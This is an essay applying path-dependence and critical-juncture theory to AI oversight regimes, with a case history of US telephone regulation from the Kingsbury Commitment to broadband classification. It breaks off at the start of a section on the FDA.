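# Path dependence and critical junctures in the formation of AI oversight regimes

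## What path dependence and critical junctures mean

An oversight regime is the set of rules, bodies and routines through which a society watches and constrains a technology and its makers. Since 2023, governments and companies have been building the first such regimes for advanced AI. Companies have signed voluntary promises, governments have opened institutes to test new models, and legislators have decided which agencies hold which powers. Some of these choices took only a few months to make, and it is not yet known whether they can bind for decades. This matters because nobody making them could know what AI would be able to do even five years later.

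Historical institutionalism, a school of political science that explains institutions by the timing and order of past events, relies on two ideas in particular. Path dependence is a process in which each step along one course makes it harder to switch to another. A critical juncture is a relatively short period in which choices are much more likely than usual to shape the later outcome, and many paths begin at one. A path may eventually lead to lock-in, where an arrangement persists because it has become too hard to leave, even if a better one exists.

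Older technologies have histories long enough to test these ideas. In the United States, telephone regulation grew out of a company's promise, drug approval became the responsibility of the Food and Drug Administration, and one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The AI cases, which are much more recent, are the companies' voluntary commitments, the American and British testing institutes, the European Union's AI Act and AI Office, the contest between American federal agencies and the states, and China's registration system.

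### Rising costs of exit

Scholars use "path dependence" in a broad sense and a narrow one, often without saying which they mean. In the broad sense, it means only that earlier events affect later ones. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, grants that this can be informative. A group that has organised 40% of its potential members is in a very different position if it once had 100% than if it once had 10%. But the broad sense does not imply that a path is hard to leave, and an early step may matter because it provokes a reaction in the opposite direction.

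Pierson therefore keeps the term for the narrow sense, which he takes from the political scientist Margaret Levi: once a country has started down a track, reversing becomes very costly. The cause is what economists call increasing returns, meaning that an arrangement becomes more attractive, relative to its rivals, the longer or more widely people use it. This definition sets a demanding standard, because one has to show that the cost of reversing rose and explain why. An institution's age is not enough, since it may have survived because it works well or because nobody ever had a reason to attack it.

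The economist Brian Arthur studied competing technologies and traced increasing returns to large set-up costs, learning through use, the gains from doing what others do, and people's efforts to back the option they expect to win. Douglass North, an economic historian, argued that all four apply to institutions as well. They might also apply to an oversight regime. A licensing agency is expensive to found. Its staff and the firms it licenses learn its procedures, other bodies write their own rules to fit, and firms that expect it to last hire compliance departments. North remarked that where institutions reward piracy, people invest in becoming good pirates. In the same way, people can adapt to an agency and help entrench it even if it works badly.

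Pierson's main contribution is an argument that politics is even more prone to such processes than markets are. He gives four reasons.

Political action is mostly collective. People who gain from a law gain whether or not they fought for it, so each has a motive to leave the work to others, and organising is hard until a group can sustain itself. Groups that get past that stage tend to last. Pierson cites the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who counted 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that share for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least fifty years, and ten were still above it about a century after their founding. That is impressive persistence, although the other 30 had dropped below the threshold.

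Politics also has many institutions that people cannot leave. Unlike an employee with a bad boss, who can look for another firm, a company or citizen with a bad regulator usually has no other regulator to choose. Laws apply even to people who dislike them, and people build skills, contacts and careers around existing laws.

Third, political authority can reinforce itself. Those who hold it can rewrite the rules to enlarge their own power, so a small initial advantage grows. Over time, the losing side stops contesting decisions it expects to lose, which makes the growing imbalance harder to see.

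Finally, politics is opaque. It has no equivalent of price or profit, long causal chains separate a decision from its effects, and people tend to absorb evidence that fits their beliefs and filter out the rest. A firm learns fairly soon that its product is bad, but a legislature may take a generation to learn that it designed a bad agency, and even then its members may disagree about which part went wrong.

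Three further features make reversal difficult once a path has begun. First, public agencies rarely face competitors that can drive them out of business. Second, politicians who face election in two years have little reason to take on a reform that hurts them now and benefits someone else later. David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined in 1981 to tackle the long-term deficit in Social Security because it was "some other guy's problem". Third, designers often make institutions hard to change on purpose. The political scientist Terry Moe pointed out that legislators know their opponents may soon hold office, so they build agencies that nobody can easily control, including themselves. This deliberate durability is usually visible in the text of the founding statute.

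Pierson acknowledges that governments can sometimes overcome path dependence by compelling a whole society to change paths at once, as Britain did when it adopted the metric system. He thinks such cases are modest, in that the switch itself is easy and the only difficulty is getting everyone to make it together.

### A worked model and its limits

The standard illustration of increasing returns is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The chance of drawing red equals the share of red balls in the urn, so each red draw makes the next draw more likely to be red.

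Suppose the urn holds *r* red balls out of *n*. With probability *r*/*n* the next draw is red and the red share becomes (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Otherwise it becomes *r*/(*n* + 1). The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is *r*/*n*. The expected share after the next draw, and therefore after any number of draws, equals the current share.

This makes it easy to calculate an intervention's effect. Adding two red balls at the very start leaves the urn with three red balls out of four and raises red's expected final share from 50% to 75%. Adding two red balls once the urn holds 100 balls, evenly split, leaves it with 52 red out of 102 and raises red's expected final share from 50% to about 51%. The chance that red ends up in the majority rises from 50% to 87.5% in the early case and to about 58% in the late one.

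Early draws also make the process unpredictable. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final share is equally likely, and a hundred trials would probably give a hundred different results. Yet each trial settles toward a stable share, because late draws hardly change the proportions. Arthur added that early accidents do not cancel out over time, and that the winning option may be less beneficial in the long run than one that lost.

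The urn is an imperfect model of government. Pierson notes that it is a special case, and that models with only two possible end states probably come closer to many path-dependent social processes. A more serious problem is that chance alone determines the result. The same is true of Arthur's other well-known example, an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. A few accidents, such as a dog running out or the position of a traffic light, tip the balance towards one side, and then everyone conforms. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, compare this with what happened in Europe. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then carried the French standard to Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and elsewhere. Chance events on the road had little to do with it. In politics, Capoccia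 and Kelemen argue, a few powerful people usually make the early choices, and they do so to bring about a particular outcome.

The urn model also has no equivalent of repeal. A legislature can undo an earlier choice and start again, but doing so is difficult. Researchers have to use the historical record to determine how difficult it is in a given case.

### Critical junctures

The idea of a turning point is old in political history, but scholars long applied it rather casually. In 2007 Capoccia and Kelemen tried to make it precise by defining a critical juncture as a relatively short period with "a substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". During such a period, the usual economic, organisational and ideological constraints temporarily loosen, so leaders have more options and their choices have larger effects.

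One condition of this definition is that a claim must name the institution for which the juncture was critical. A war or a financial crash may leave many institutions unchanged, and a single agency may face its decisive moment in an otherwise quiet year. The claim that 2023 was a critical juncture can therefore be checked if it refers to the decision about where to place the American testing institute, but not if it refers only to "AI".

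The juncture must also be short relative to what follows. A decade of upheaval can count as a juncture for an outcome a century later, but hardly for one a year later. The longer a supposedly open period lasts, the more likely it is that old constraints have returned or new ones have appeared while people were still deciding.

A critical juncture does not have to produce change. If leaders seriously considered an alternative, could have adopted it and narrowly rejected it, the moment was still critical. Capoccia and Kelemen call this a near miss. Leaving out near misses would bias any comparison, because it would include only the moments that led to change.

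Critical junctures do not include tipping points, where pressure builds for years until it crosses a threshold. The outcome may arrive suddenly, but its probability had been rising all along, and no brief set of decisions made the difference.

*Introduction to Symposium on Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (2017) defines critical junctures differently, as major episodes of institutional innovation that generate an enduring legacy. This definition excludes near misses. It also means that researchers can recognise a juncture only after its legacy has had time to appear, so no decision about AI oversight since 2023 can yet qualify. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition is more useful for recent events because it directs attention to what decision-makers could have done at the time, which the record may already show, but it cannot establish that a legacy exists. Both definitions come with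 the same caution, that any claimed juncture is a hypothesis and the researcher has to show that it fits the facts.

How critical was a given juncture? Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures. The probability jump is the rise in the likelihood of the eventual outcome between its lowest point, just before or during the juncture, and the juncture's end; it counts for more when the final probability is close to certainty. Temporal leverage is the length of the legacy divided by the length of the juncture. They combine the two as follows:

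criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

Here P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, P₁ is its probability afterwards, T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The first part of the formula gives about 0.33 for a decision that raises the probability of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.6, and about 0.05 for a last-minute decision that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. The logarithm in the second part keeps very old events from always scoring highest just because they are old.

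Nobody can assign such probabilities to history accurately, and the two authors say they do not expect historians to calculate scores. The formula makes explicit what people are already arguing about. For AI, it shows where the evidence is thin. Their example of high temporal leverage is the last month before Hitler became chancellor, which led to a regime of twelve years, giving a ratio of 144 and a logarithm of about 5. For a choice made over six months in 2023, the legacy so far covers about three years, so the ratio is 6 and the logarithm about 1.8, though the ratio may keep rising for decades or stop next year.

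The German case also shows what good evidence looks like. Capoccia and Kelemen rely on the historian Henry Turner, who reconstructed January 1933 almost day by day. In Turner's account, a return to full democracy was no longer possible by then, but a military regime was. About a dozen men controlled the decision, and he concluded from the documents that they were free to choose otherwise.

Their other example, which is much closer to the design of regulatory bodies, is how the European Union slowly turned a set of treaties into something like a constitution. Capoccia and Kelemen place the turning point at Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which lets national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. They choose it over the more obvious candidates, two rulings in 1963 and 1964 in which the Court held that European law gives rights directly to individuals and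 overrides conflicting national law. The clause brought the Court a steady flow of cases, gave national judges its support in domestic disputes, and gave litigants a way to put pressure on their own governments, so everyone who used it had reason to keep using it. Even without the two rulings, the Court would probably have reached the same doctrines later, because it had the motive and Article 177 kept bringing it cases that it might never have received otherwise.

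A minor German customs official had proposed Article 177. The governments that signed the treaty chose to accept it but did not foresee its effects, which is slightly at odds with the two authors' emphasis on powerful actors. This suggests that the provisions most worth watching in a new oversight regime may be procedural ones, such as who can bring a case or who must hand over information, rather than those that received the most publicity.

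Capoccia and Kelemen borrow rules from earlier work on counterfactuals to constrain claims about what might have happened. The alternative must have been available to people at the time and considered by them, and ideally it narrowly lost. It should require as few other changes to history as possible. The supposed effect should not come so long after the cause that everything else would have changed in between.

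### Change without a rupture

Much of the research since the early 2000s suggests that institutions also change between critical junctures, so the founding of an oversight regime may leave much about it undecided. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) describes four ways an institution can become quite different without any dramatic break.

Displacement is the replacement of old rules by new ones. It can be sudden, as in a revolution, or slow, as when market institutions in China developed alongside state-controlled ones and drew people away from them.

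Layering means adding new rules beside or on top of old ones. Conservatives in several European countries could not abolish public pensions, which Social Democrats defended, so they added voluntary private pensions and hoped the balance would shift toward them.

Drift is a change in an institution's effect that occurs because circumstances change while its rules stay the same. For years, Japan's Liberal Democrats declined to reassign parliamentary seats as people moved to the cities, so rural votes gained weight without anyone amending the rule. Drift is a hazard for the oversight of a fast-moving technology, since a threshold that covers only the largest AI models in one year may cover hundreds of ordinary ones a few years later.

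Conversion turns an existing institution or power to a new purpose. In the early 1980s, for example, the French Socialists passed labour laws to strengthen weak trade unions by giving workers more voice inside each firm. Employers used ambiguities in those laws to set up company-level bodies that competed with the unions, and the unions ended up weaker.

Mahoney and Thelen argue that which of these is likely depends on how easily defenders of the existing arrangement can block change and how much discretion the rules leave to those who interpret and enforce them.

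| | Rules leave little discretion | Rules leave much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot easily block change | Displacement | Conversion |

Strong defenders of an institution can stop a repeal and usually an open reinterpretation. They have more trouble preventing an addition that leaves the old rule standing, and even more trouble preventing drift, because keeping an institution effective in a changing world requires action, which the power to block can't produce. When defenders are weak, opponents may as well replace tight rules, but loose rules are hardly worth replacing, since a new minister or a clever company can make them serve another end.

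These are tendencies, and a single institution may go through several of them in turn. But the table yields testable expectations. An American agency whose powers only Congress can change should mostly experience layering and drift. An office that a minister created by announcement, with a loosely worded mandate (the tasks and powers that a law or order gives to an agency), should be open to conversion.

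### Objections to the theory

In 1995 the economists S. J. Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whose argument Pierson sets out at length, raised one of the earliest objections when they questioned whether lock-in is ever inefficient in a sense that matters. If nobody could have known at the time that another option was better, the choice was not a mistake. If somebody could have known, they could have made money by backing the better option, which patents and capital markets exist to make possible. Avoidable inefficiency should therefore be rare. Critics have also disputed many of the textbook examples, including the QWERTY keyboard, by denying that a superior technology lost.

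Pierson concedes that the argument has force for firms choosing between products but denies that it applies to institutions. No one can patent a better regulatory agency or raise venture capital to found one, and politicians, unlike investors, seldom benefit from results that arrive after they have left. This seems right. The other half of the objection holds up better. Pierson agrees that the appropriate test for policy, as opposed to historical explanation, is whether a better course was feasible. So a critic of the choices made in 2023 has to show that a better one was visible at the time, not just in hindsight.

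The political scientists Dan Slater and Erica Simmons raised a different challenge in 2010, arguing that countries often diverge after a common shock because they already differed before it. If so, inherited conditions largely determined what leaders seemed to choose at the juncture. In the handbook chapter *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia accepts their warning against careless comparison but lists three situations in which prior conditions explain too little.

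Prior conditions limit the possible outcomes but do not always determine which one occurs. The conditions for a change may exist for decades without producing it, because nobody mobilises the people who want it. Demand for parliamentary reform in Britain went back to the middle of the eighteenth century, but the Reform Act came only in 1832, after a series of decisions by a few politicians. A change may also narrowly fail when every condition favours it, or the outcome may be one that none of the participants wanted. Confessional parties arose in much of Western Europe although both the Catholic Church and conservative politicians opposed forming them, and none arose in France, where the conditions looked right. Establishing how wide the range of options was in a given case requires archives and testimony, and for AI much of that material is not yet public.

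The most serious difficulty comes from gradualists such as Mahoney and Thelen. In *Comparative Political Studies*, Capoccia describes a general shift of emphasis in the field towards institutional change, with theories of gradual change from within especially influential. If rival groups continually amend and reinterpret an institution, its founding may explain little about what it does thirty years later. In the handbook chapter, Capoccia accepts this for institutions that do develop that way. He also accepts a related point by Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo, who study countries where governments often overturn formal rules or fail to enforce them. People there do not build skills and organisations around the rules, so the rules stay easy to overturn, and the next government overturns them again.

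Levitsky and Murillo had developing countries in mind, but the mechanism could apply elsewhere. A voluntary commitment without penalties, or an office that the next administration may close, gives companies little reason to organise themselves around it, so it may remain easy to abandon even if it came early. Being first helps in the urn model because the balls stay in the urn, whereas a political arrangement has to last long enough, and be taken seriously enough, for others to invest in it.

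Defenders of path dependence reply that they never claimed institutions stop changing. Pierson describes bounded change, which continues within limits until something erodes the mechanism that sustains the arrangement. North made a similar point: earlier decisions narrow the choices at each step, but real alternatives remain, and the past alone does not determine the outcome. The reply is reasonable, but a theory that allows for both stability and change can end up fitting any outcome. It explains something only when a researcher names the mechanism, such as sunk investment in a licensing procedure or a lobby that benefits from it, and then finds that the arrangement held while the mechanism worked and gave way when it failed. Capoccia says that the field still lacks a good account of when to expect self-reinforcement and when to expect gradual transformation.

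### The claim as applied to AI

Charlotte Stix, then a doctoral researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, applied this argument to AI before the present institutions existed. She wrote *Foundations for the Future* (2021) for the people who would soon be setting up AI agencies. She argued that new institutions are hard to change once established, and that their make-up would therefore "constrain or catalyse" later attempts to govern the technology. She expected early decisions about whether to found an institution to have a lock-in effect, including decisions not to found one.

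She treated AI as a special case because experts cannot forecast its progress, so designers cannot fit institutions to it in advance. Governments will face surprises, and they will respond with the bodies and legal texts they already have because that is quicker than inventing new ones. Her paper sorts the design choices into purpose (what a body is for), geography (which countries belong to it) and capacity (what equipment and staff it has). On capacity, she describes something close to Pierson's self-feeding power. An agency that cannot run its own tests has to rely on others, including companies, to learn what the technology can do, and those others can then shape the rules in their own interest.

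Stix supports the lock-in claim mainly by citing general work on institutions. She does not test it on AI bodies, which hardly existed in 2021. She also cites the argument that adding a new institution is sometimes easier than changing or dismantling an old one, which is a form of layering. This weakens the lock-in claim, because if that option stays open, a poor first agency complicates later oversight but does not necessarily lock policymakers into it.

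In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control early on, when nobody can foresee its harms well enough to know what to control. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive. He advised preferring decisions whose mistakes are easy to detect and cheap to correct.

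The dilemma concerns the technology, while path dependence in Stix's sense concerns the institutions that oversee it, and the two can support opposite choices. There is reason to build strong institutions early if AI itself is about to become hard to steer, but to keep them provisional if the institutions are about to become hard to change. Someone founding an agency under both pressures has to guess which will happen first. Knowing how often, and by what means, earlier oversight regimes became hard to change would make that guess easier.

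### Questions for each case

Taken together, the definitions and the objections lead to four questions that one can put to any oversight regime, old or new.

- What options were open? The answer should name the institution, the people who decided and the alternatives they actually considered, including any that narrowly lost. If there was only one live option, there was no juncture.
- What raised the cost of reversal? Age is not an answer. Possible answers include money already spent, skills, organised beneficiaries, rules written to fit and deliberate entrenchment in law. For a recent arrangement the honest answer may be that nothing has raised it yet.
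- What changed later, and how? An institution may keep its name and its statute while layering, conversion, drift or displacement alters what it does.
- What would plausibly have happened otherwise? If the same result was likely to arrive a few years later by another route, as with the European Court's two rulings, the early choice mattered less than it seems.

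## Telephone regulation in the United States, from a company's promise to broadband

On 19 December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, a vice-president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), sent the US Attorney General a letter promising three things. AT&T would sell its controlling stake in Western Union, the country's main telegraph company. It would stop buying independent telephone companies that competed with it, and it would let independents connect to its long-distance lines. The letter became known as the Kingsbury Commitment, and people in the industry still consider it a milestone. Like the promises AI companies made in 2023, it was a company's own offer, made while the government was considering something harsher. AT&T went on to run a regulated monopoly until 1984, so the letter may appear to have settled seventy years of policy.

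### The threat behind the letter

AT&T and the local companies it controlled, together called the Bell System, lost their main patent protection in 1894. Thousands of independent companies then entered the business. Many towns had two systems that did not connect, an arrangement known as dual service, so a shop that wanted to reach everyone had to pay for two telephones. By 1907 the independents had about half the country's telephones.

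Theodore Vail, who returned to lead AT&T that year, wanted a single national system run by Bell and supervised by regulators. He bought rivals where he could. He also offered connections to independents in places Bell did not serve, which weakened the rival networks that depended on those independents. Mueller's *Universal Service* (1997), a history based largely on AT&T's archives, calculates that Bell had connected 25% of the telephones of these non-competing independents at the start of 1907 and 87% at the start of 1913.

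By late 1913 AT&T's success had brought it lawsuits over rates or competition in almost every state, and a federal antitrust suit in the Pacific Northwest. Postmaster General Albert Burleson was helping two congressmen draft a bill to nationalise the long-distance lines. AT&T also learned that the government would treat its planned purchase of a large group of Ohio independents as a violation of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. Kingsbury's letter removed the threat of federal prosecution for the time being and quietened some calls for public ownership. President Wilson (1913), in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, told his Attorney General he was gratified that AT&T should "volunteer to adjust the business to the conditions of competition".

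The offer to connect independents was much narrower than it sounded. It covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, although about 95% of calls went no further than that. An independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange, pay ten cents a call on top of the normal charge, and let Bell carry the call the rest of the way. Bell's customers could not call the independent's customers. Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent used these terms. The letter also did not cover telephone rates, calls between rival systems in the same town, or the non-competing independents, most of which Vail had already tied to Bell.

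The ban on purchases had more effect, stopping hundreds of negotiations, but the government soon loosened it. As Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* recounts, the Attorney General's office allowed Bell to buy a competing system in 1914, and in 1917 the Justice Department agreed to purchases if Bell sold an equal number of telephones to independents elsewhere. The companies therefore traded territories. Bell took Buffalo, for example, and the independents took Rochester and Jamestown. Bell's national share stayed about the same, but customers in all three cities lost the choice between two companies.

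Congress removed what was left of the ban with the Willis-Graham Act of June 1921. The act let the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the railway regulator that also oversaw telephones, approve a telephone merger after a public hearing if the merger served customers and the public interest. Any federal law that prohibited the merger then no longer applied to it (U.S. Congress, 1921). The ICC approved 271 of the 274 applications it received by 1934. Bell's share of the country's telephones rose from 64% in 1921 to 83% in 1939.

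### Whether the promise caused the monopoly

Mueller calls the commitment "a brief pause on the road to regulated monopoly", and his figures support this. The letter slowed a decline in competition that had begun well before it. The number of cities of more than 5,000 people with competing systems fell from 466 in January 1907 to 293 in January 1914, just after the letter. It fell by only 32 over the next two years, when the ban still had some force, and by another 114 in the two years after that.

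Much of the pressure came from users, because a telephone is worth more when it reaches more people. The independent in Buffalo advertised low rates and installed automatic switching, yet subscribers kept moving to Bell's larger network. In nearby Jamestown, where the same independent had the larger network, it gained on Bell. This is the increasing-returns mechanism Pierson describes, and it did not depend on any promise to the government.

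Connecting the rival systems would have given users the same reach without a monopoly, and some cities seriously considered it. Los Angeles voters backed compulsory connection in 1915 by 63,194 to 14,921. However, the city's engineer had already estimated that running the link would cost about a third of the two companies' combined revenue each year. The main difficulty was the size of the two systems, and their incompatible equipment added to the expense. The engineer recommended a merger, which the city then forced by refusing to renew Bell's franchise. State commissions also discouraged competition. Ohio's commission refused to let a new company into one village even though it offered lower rates and had the village government's support.

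Mueller does not conclude that monopoly was inevitable. Strong independents still operated in several large cities in 1914, and state and federal officials had the legal power to block every merger. They chose not to, usually with the approval of local voters and businesses. If there was a critical juncture, it was probably this series of waivers, ending with the 1921 Act. But the series does not fit neatly with Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, because it was many small decisions spread over seven years, most with the same result.

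Europe offers a rough test of what would have happened without the letter. In most European countries the state ran the telephones. A British court ruled in 1880 that the Telegraph Act of 1869, passed before the telephone existed, gave the Post Office a monopoly over telephones. The Post Office took over the main private network in 1912. These countries ended up with telephone monopolies without a Kingsbury Commitment, which makes it harder to believe that the letter produced one in America.

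The clearest difference was private ownership, which also predated the letter. *One System, Universal Service?* (2018) traces it to the telegraph. In 1843 Congress gave Samuel Morse and his allies $30,000 to build a first line, which they expected to lead to a government-sponsored network, but private companies built the rest. The letter may still have helped to keep the telephones private, since it weakened the case for nationalisation at a dangerous moment for AT&T. The country may therefore have come close to public ownership, but the evidence is thin. The bill was still being drafted, and when the Post Office did take control of the telephones in August 1918, as a wartime measure, it gave them back after a year.

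Competition shaped the telephone network long after it disappeared. In 1912 the United States had 8.8 telephones per 100 people and Europe had 0.7. Mueller attributes much of the gap to the race between Bell and the independents to wire new places, and notes that Sweden, the only European country with significant competition, also had the most telephones. Differences in wealth and geography must explain some of the gap. The number of American exchanges hardly changed between 1917 and 1990, so the competing companies had largely decided by 1917 where the network would go.

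### A category from the railways

A common carrier is a business that transports goods, people or messages for anyone who will pay. The law requires it to serve everyone on reasonable terms, charge fair rates and not favour some customers over others. Congress wrote these duties into railway law in 1887. In 1910 it amended that law to declare telephone and telegraph companies common carriers too, and put them under the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), as the reference entry *Mann-Elkins Act* explains.

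The Communications Act of 1934 moved this authority to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Title II of the Act repeated the railway duties, often in nearly the same words. The Act defined a common carrier as anyone "engaged as a common carrier for hire", a circular definition that makes sense only to someone who knows the earlier law.

Congress borrowed the old text because it was mainly reorganising. The House committee said it aimed to codify existing law, gather powers from several bodies into one commission, and postpone the more difficult questions until after further study. The committee thought the ICC was too busy with railways, and too short of money, to supervise a company as large as AT&T. Time's *A.T. & T. v. U.S. Control* describes how AT&T's president, Walter Gifford, told a Senate committee that he favoured regulation but opposed a federal commission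 on the railway model. Congress created the commission despite his objection, but it kept the railway categories and postponed designing a new system for communications.

### How the monopoly ended

By the 1970s the monopoly had many of the supports that Pierson's theory predicts. The most important was a hidden subsidy. The same local wires carried local and long-distance calls, so regulators had to decide how to divide the cost of the wires between the two services. Charging more of it to long distance kept household bills down. In 1951 AT&T and the association of state regulators proposed increasing the long-distance share. The FCC resisted until a senator intervened, and the share rose from 3% to 5%. Later changes were far larger, and a formula adopted in 1970 in effect counted each interstate minute three times. In 1980 dollars, the average household charge fell from $14.70 a month in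 1965 to $8.60 in 1980.

Households, state regulators and AT&T all had reason to defend this arrangement. AT&T's supporters argued that only a monopoly could provide universal service, meaning an affordable telephone in every home. Mueller shows that this meaning dates from the 1970s. Vail had used the phrase for a network in which every subscriber could call every other, and the people who drafted the 1934 Act had not discussed household coverage.

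The monopoly fell anyway, beginning with equipment. AT&T's terms of service barred customers from attaching other firms' devices to its network. In 1968 the FCC struck down this ban in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked two-way radios to ordinary telephones. The FCC relied on the requirement that a carrier's terms be reasonable, converting a rule that had so far served to supervise the monopoly into one that opened part of the market to competitors. It later set technical standards that let customers plug in approved equipment from any maker, including the modems that would connect home computers to the internet. From 1969 the FCC also licensed rivals such as MCI to carry long-distance traffic by microwave radio, which was much cheaper than building a second national network of wires.

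The Justice Department completed the break by suing AT&T under the Sherman Act in 1974. The two sides settled in January 1982, and Judge Harold Greene approved a modified settlement that August. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional firms. The Bell System had about $150 billion in assets and more than a million employees at the time. The Willis-Graham Act had shielded mergers that the ICC approved, but it had not exempted AT&T's treatment of competitors from antitrust law. The Justice Department and the courts could therefore still act against AT&T without the agreement of the FCC, the state regulators or anyone else with a stake in the subsidy.

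### One question decides the rules for broadband

The FCC and the common-carrier category survived the break-up, and both shaped the dispute over internet access. That dispute began in the 1960s, when businesses started using computers over telephone lines. A 1956 antitrust settlement confined AT&T to regulated communications, which raised the question of which new services counted as communications. The FCC took up that question in a series of proceedings called the Computer Inquiries.

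The first, which ended in 1971, tried to separate communications from data processing but left mixed services to case-by-case judgement. The second, in 1980, set a firmer rule. Common-carrier duties applied to "basic" services, which only moved a customer's information, but not to "enhanced" services, which used a computer to change the information, add to it or let the customer interact with stored data. A telephone company that sold enhanced services also had to offer the underlying transmission to competitors.

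The Telecommunications Act of 1996 wrote a similar distinction into statute. "Telecommunications" means sending information of the user's choosing without changing its form or content, and a company that sells this to the public is a common carrier. An "information service" offers the ability to store, process or retrieve information "via telecommunications". The distinction suited the dial-up internet of the time, in which one company usually supplied the telephone line and another, such as America Online, supplied the internet service.

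With broadband, one company usually supplies both the transmission and the information service. A customer could be buying transmission with a few extras, such as the system that looks up web addresses, or an information service that includes transmission. The statute does not specify which, but nearly everything the FCC may do depends on the classification. In 2002 the FCC classified cable broadband as an information service, and in 2005 the Supreme Court upheld that decision 6–3 in *Brand X*. The Court found the word "offer" in the statute ambiguous and followed the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, compared the cable companies to a pizzeria that delivers but denies that it offers delivery.

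*Brand X* also confirmed that an agency could later change its position, and net neutrality soon gave the FCC a reason to do so. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike, which is close to a common carrier's duty not to discriminate. According to Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down*, the FCC issued the principle as voluntary guidelines in 2005 and tried to enforce them in 2008. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in 2010 that the FCC had no authority to do so. In 2014 the court struck down most of the FCC's later binding rules because they imposed common-carrier duties on companies that the FCC had said were not common carriers. After that, the FCC could impose the rules only by reclassifying the companies.

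| FCC decision | Broadband classified as | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable only) | Information service | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2016 |
| 2018 | Information service | D.C. Circuit upheld most of it in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit set it aside in 2025 |

Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* points out that the D.C. Circuit accepted opposite readings of the same words as reasonable. The inherited category also fit broadband poorly. Title II included powers over rates that Congress had designed for monopolies, so in 2015 the FCC had to reclassify broadband and then promise not to use most of the powers it had gained. Congress could have written rules specifically for broadband. The House passed a bill in 2019 to restore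 the 2015 rules, but the Senate never voted on it.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, a case about fishing regulation, and told courts to decide for themselves what a statute means. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, followed that instruction and held that internet providers offer "only an 'information service'", as quoted in Free State Foundation's *Court Sets Aside FCC's New Title II Order* (2025). Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) explains that the FCC therefore has no general direct role in regulating home or mobile broadband unless Congress acts. The advocacy groups that had defended the 2024 rules decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court.

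For twenty years, the category itself was hard to change, but three of the FCC's five commissioners could reverse its application to broadband. A reversal would now probably need an Act of Congress or a Supreme Court ruling. The lock-in became much tighter long after the original choice because courts changed how they treat agencies in general.

The categories also outlasted the monopoly because they were easier to maintain. To preserve its monopoly, AT&T had to keep winning favourable rulings and keep competitors off its network, which new technology made harder every year. The categories could survive as long as Congress failed to agree on replacements. Lawyers, companies and judges also based decades of argument on them, and each side in the broadband dispute had more to gain from getting broadband classified in its favour than from abandoning the categories.

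The states have since added their own rules. Their net neutrality laws stayed in force after the Sixth Circuit's ruling, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reported, and the federal government is now using conditions on funding to weaken them. In November 2026 California accepted $1.4 billion in federal funds to bring broadband to 270,000 people. Johnson (2026), in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, explains that the terms require states to stop enforcing net neutrality and any rules that affect broadband prices, but California challenged the terms and said it would stand by its laws.

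The two sides are also still arguing about which level of government may regulate broadband. Providers had persuaded the Sixth Circuit that the FCC could not impose common-carrier rules on them, but in September 2026 a cable industry group argued that the FCC could stop states from regulating broadband rates, according to Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*. Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, reports that in addition to net neutrality, California intends to enforce its "carrier of last resort" rules, under which a telephone company must serve anyone in its territory who asks.

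## Drug approval and the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Few regulators have this kind of power over a product, and people who want governments to license advanced AI often take the FDA as their model. Congress built up this power through three laws, passed in 1906, 1938 and 1962, each after a scandal or disaster. This pattern has encouraged a simple explanation that *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, 2007) describes as the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event rouses the public and the outcry drives politicians to regulate. One way to test this explanation is to ask which bill already existed before each event and what the event changed.

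### Three disasters and the bills that preceded them

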